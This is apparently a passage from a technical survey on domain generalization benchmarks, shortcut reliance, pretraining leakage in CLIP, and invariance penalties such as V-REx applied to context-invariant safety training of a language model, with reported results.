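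### Test environments that reward the shortcut

A successful invariance method can even lose to ERM on a benchmark that tests only mild shifts. In the worked Gaussian example, the predictor that used environmental features had an error rate of 4.8% in an environment with mean $(1,1)$, compared with 15.9% for the invariant predictor. The environmental features were less informative there than in training, but their correlation with the label kept the same sign.

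*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) examines "accuracy on the line", the pattern in which models with higher accuracy in the training environments also tend to have higher accuracy in the test environment. If shortcuts did serious harm at test time, one would expect the models that exploit them best in training to do worse there. The paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a test environment to reveal reliance on shortcuts, and proves that the pattern disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets it audits show the pattern.

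If color agreed with the label 80% of the time at test in Colored MNIST, the test environment would differ from training, but a color classifier would still beat a digit classifier. The digit classifier would do better only if the agreement fell below its own accuracy of 75%. Most DomainBed datasets change the style or source of the images, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that these changes probably do not affect the relation between image and label.

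A test environment that reverses a spurious correlation is not enough to expose a method's reliance on it if training already includes a similar environment. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) added a fourth environment to Colored MNIST. The compared methods still did badly in their worst environment when color in the added one predicted the label less reliably but in the same direction. When the added environment reversed the relation between color and label, their worst results came close to their typical ones.

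The average agreement between color and label explains the difference. If the environments are equally large, color predicts the label correctly in 80% of training examples in the first case, more often than the digit does, but in only 63% in the second. ERM should therefore favor the digit in the second case, so equal performance could mean that both methods succeed.

Pooling the test examples can also hide a model's reliance on a shortcut. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which models that are more accurate in the training environment do worse. Some of these groups contained more than half of the test set. Such a search will always turn up a few examples by chance, so the argument depends on how large and coherent the groups are.

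The film-review experiment with actors' names in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* shows that pooling all test examples into one score can hide a method's advantage on some of them. With a large penalty weight, IRMv1 had lower overall test accuracy than ERM (70.4% compared with 73.9%), but it was more accurate on reviews where the name was misleading (67.1% compared with 57.4%).

### When pretraining has covered the test environment

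DomainBed starts from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that the usual definition of domain generalization does not address pretrained weights, which could leak information about the test environment.

The concern is greater for CLIP, whose training images come from the web. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025), Son, Zhao and colleagues argue that CLIP's training data probably includes the kinds of images in most existing benchmarks. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. Fine-tuning helped less on datasets whose images and class names differed more from ImageNet's (correlation −0.76).

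They also tried to make CLIP forget the image styles in DomainNet. They trained it so that a classifier could not distinguish its features for these images from those for random noise, while training it on ordinary captioned images to preserve its general abilities. Zero-shot accuracy fell from 64.3% to 53.0% on clip art and from 57.9% to 45.5% on sketches.

This only roughly approximates a model that has never seen such images. Accuracy on ImageNet also fell, from 54.2% to 48.8%, so the procedure reduced performance beyond the targeted styles. The experiment supports the view that benchmark scores depend on prior exposure, but it cannot measure how much.

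Son and colleagues also report that directly forcing CLIP's features to be the same across environments did worse than standard fine-tuning. They attribute this to the loss of useful knowledge from pretraining. This loss can't occur in the Gaussian model, because its learner starts with no knowledge to lose.

### Invariance penalties in language models

For language models, different wordings of the same request can serve as environments. A model should refuse a harmful request whether the request is stated plainly or inside a role-play. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* tested a V-REx penalty in this setting, after predicting from a two-context calculation that the penalty could make the model do worse in the more reliable context.

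The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-14B, an open language model, on safety, moral reasoning and mathematics. Each task had "anchor" versions, such as multiple-choice questions that a program can grade, and open-ended versions. In safety and moral reasoning, another language model graded the open-ended answers, less reliably than a program grades the anchor versions. The baseline was GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. To this baseline they added either V-REx or their own penalty, which acts only on the open-ended versions.

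The table gives the share of tasks on which the model answered every version correctly. The new prompts came from different generating models and procedures than the familiar ones.

| Task and prompts | GRPO | With V-REx | With anchored penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, familiar | 71.2% | 35.4% | 84.6% |
| Moral reasoning, familiar | 34.3% | 7.2% | 59.9% |
| Mathematics, familiar | 64.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% |
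| Safety, new | 13.7% | 8.8% | 60.8% |
| Moral reasoning, new | 14.7% | 3.7% | 47.8% |
| Mathematics, new | 40.7% | 42.5% | 61.1% |

V-REx did severe damage on the familiar safety and moral tasks but little in mathematics, where a program can check most answers. The damage was therefore greatest where the reliability of supervision differed most between versions, as the calculation predicts. This pattern resembles V-REx's weakness in the cause-and-effect example, where a good predictor also has unequal risks.

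The evidence for the mechanism is less direct. The calculation predicts that accuracy on the anchors will fall. Average accuracy on familiar safety prompts fell from 96.9% to 82.2%, but this average combines the anchors with the open-ended versions, so it does not show that accuracy on the anchors fell.

When the risks of two contexts are averaged, V-REx pushes the model to do worse on the anchor only if the penalty weight times the gap in risk exceeds about 1. The anchored penalty had a weight of 0.0008, and at that weight V-REx would need a gap of about 1,250. Either V-REx had a much larger weight, or something else contributed to the damage. This comparison is rough because GRPO rescales its rewards. Separate accuracy curves for the anchors at several V-REx weights would test the explanation directly.
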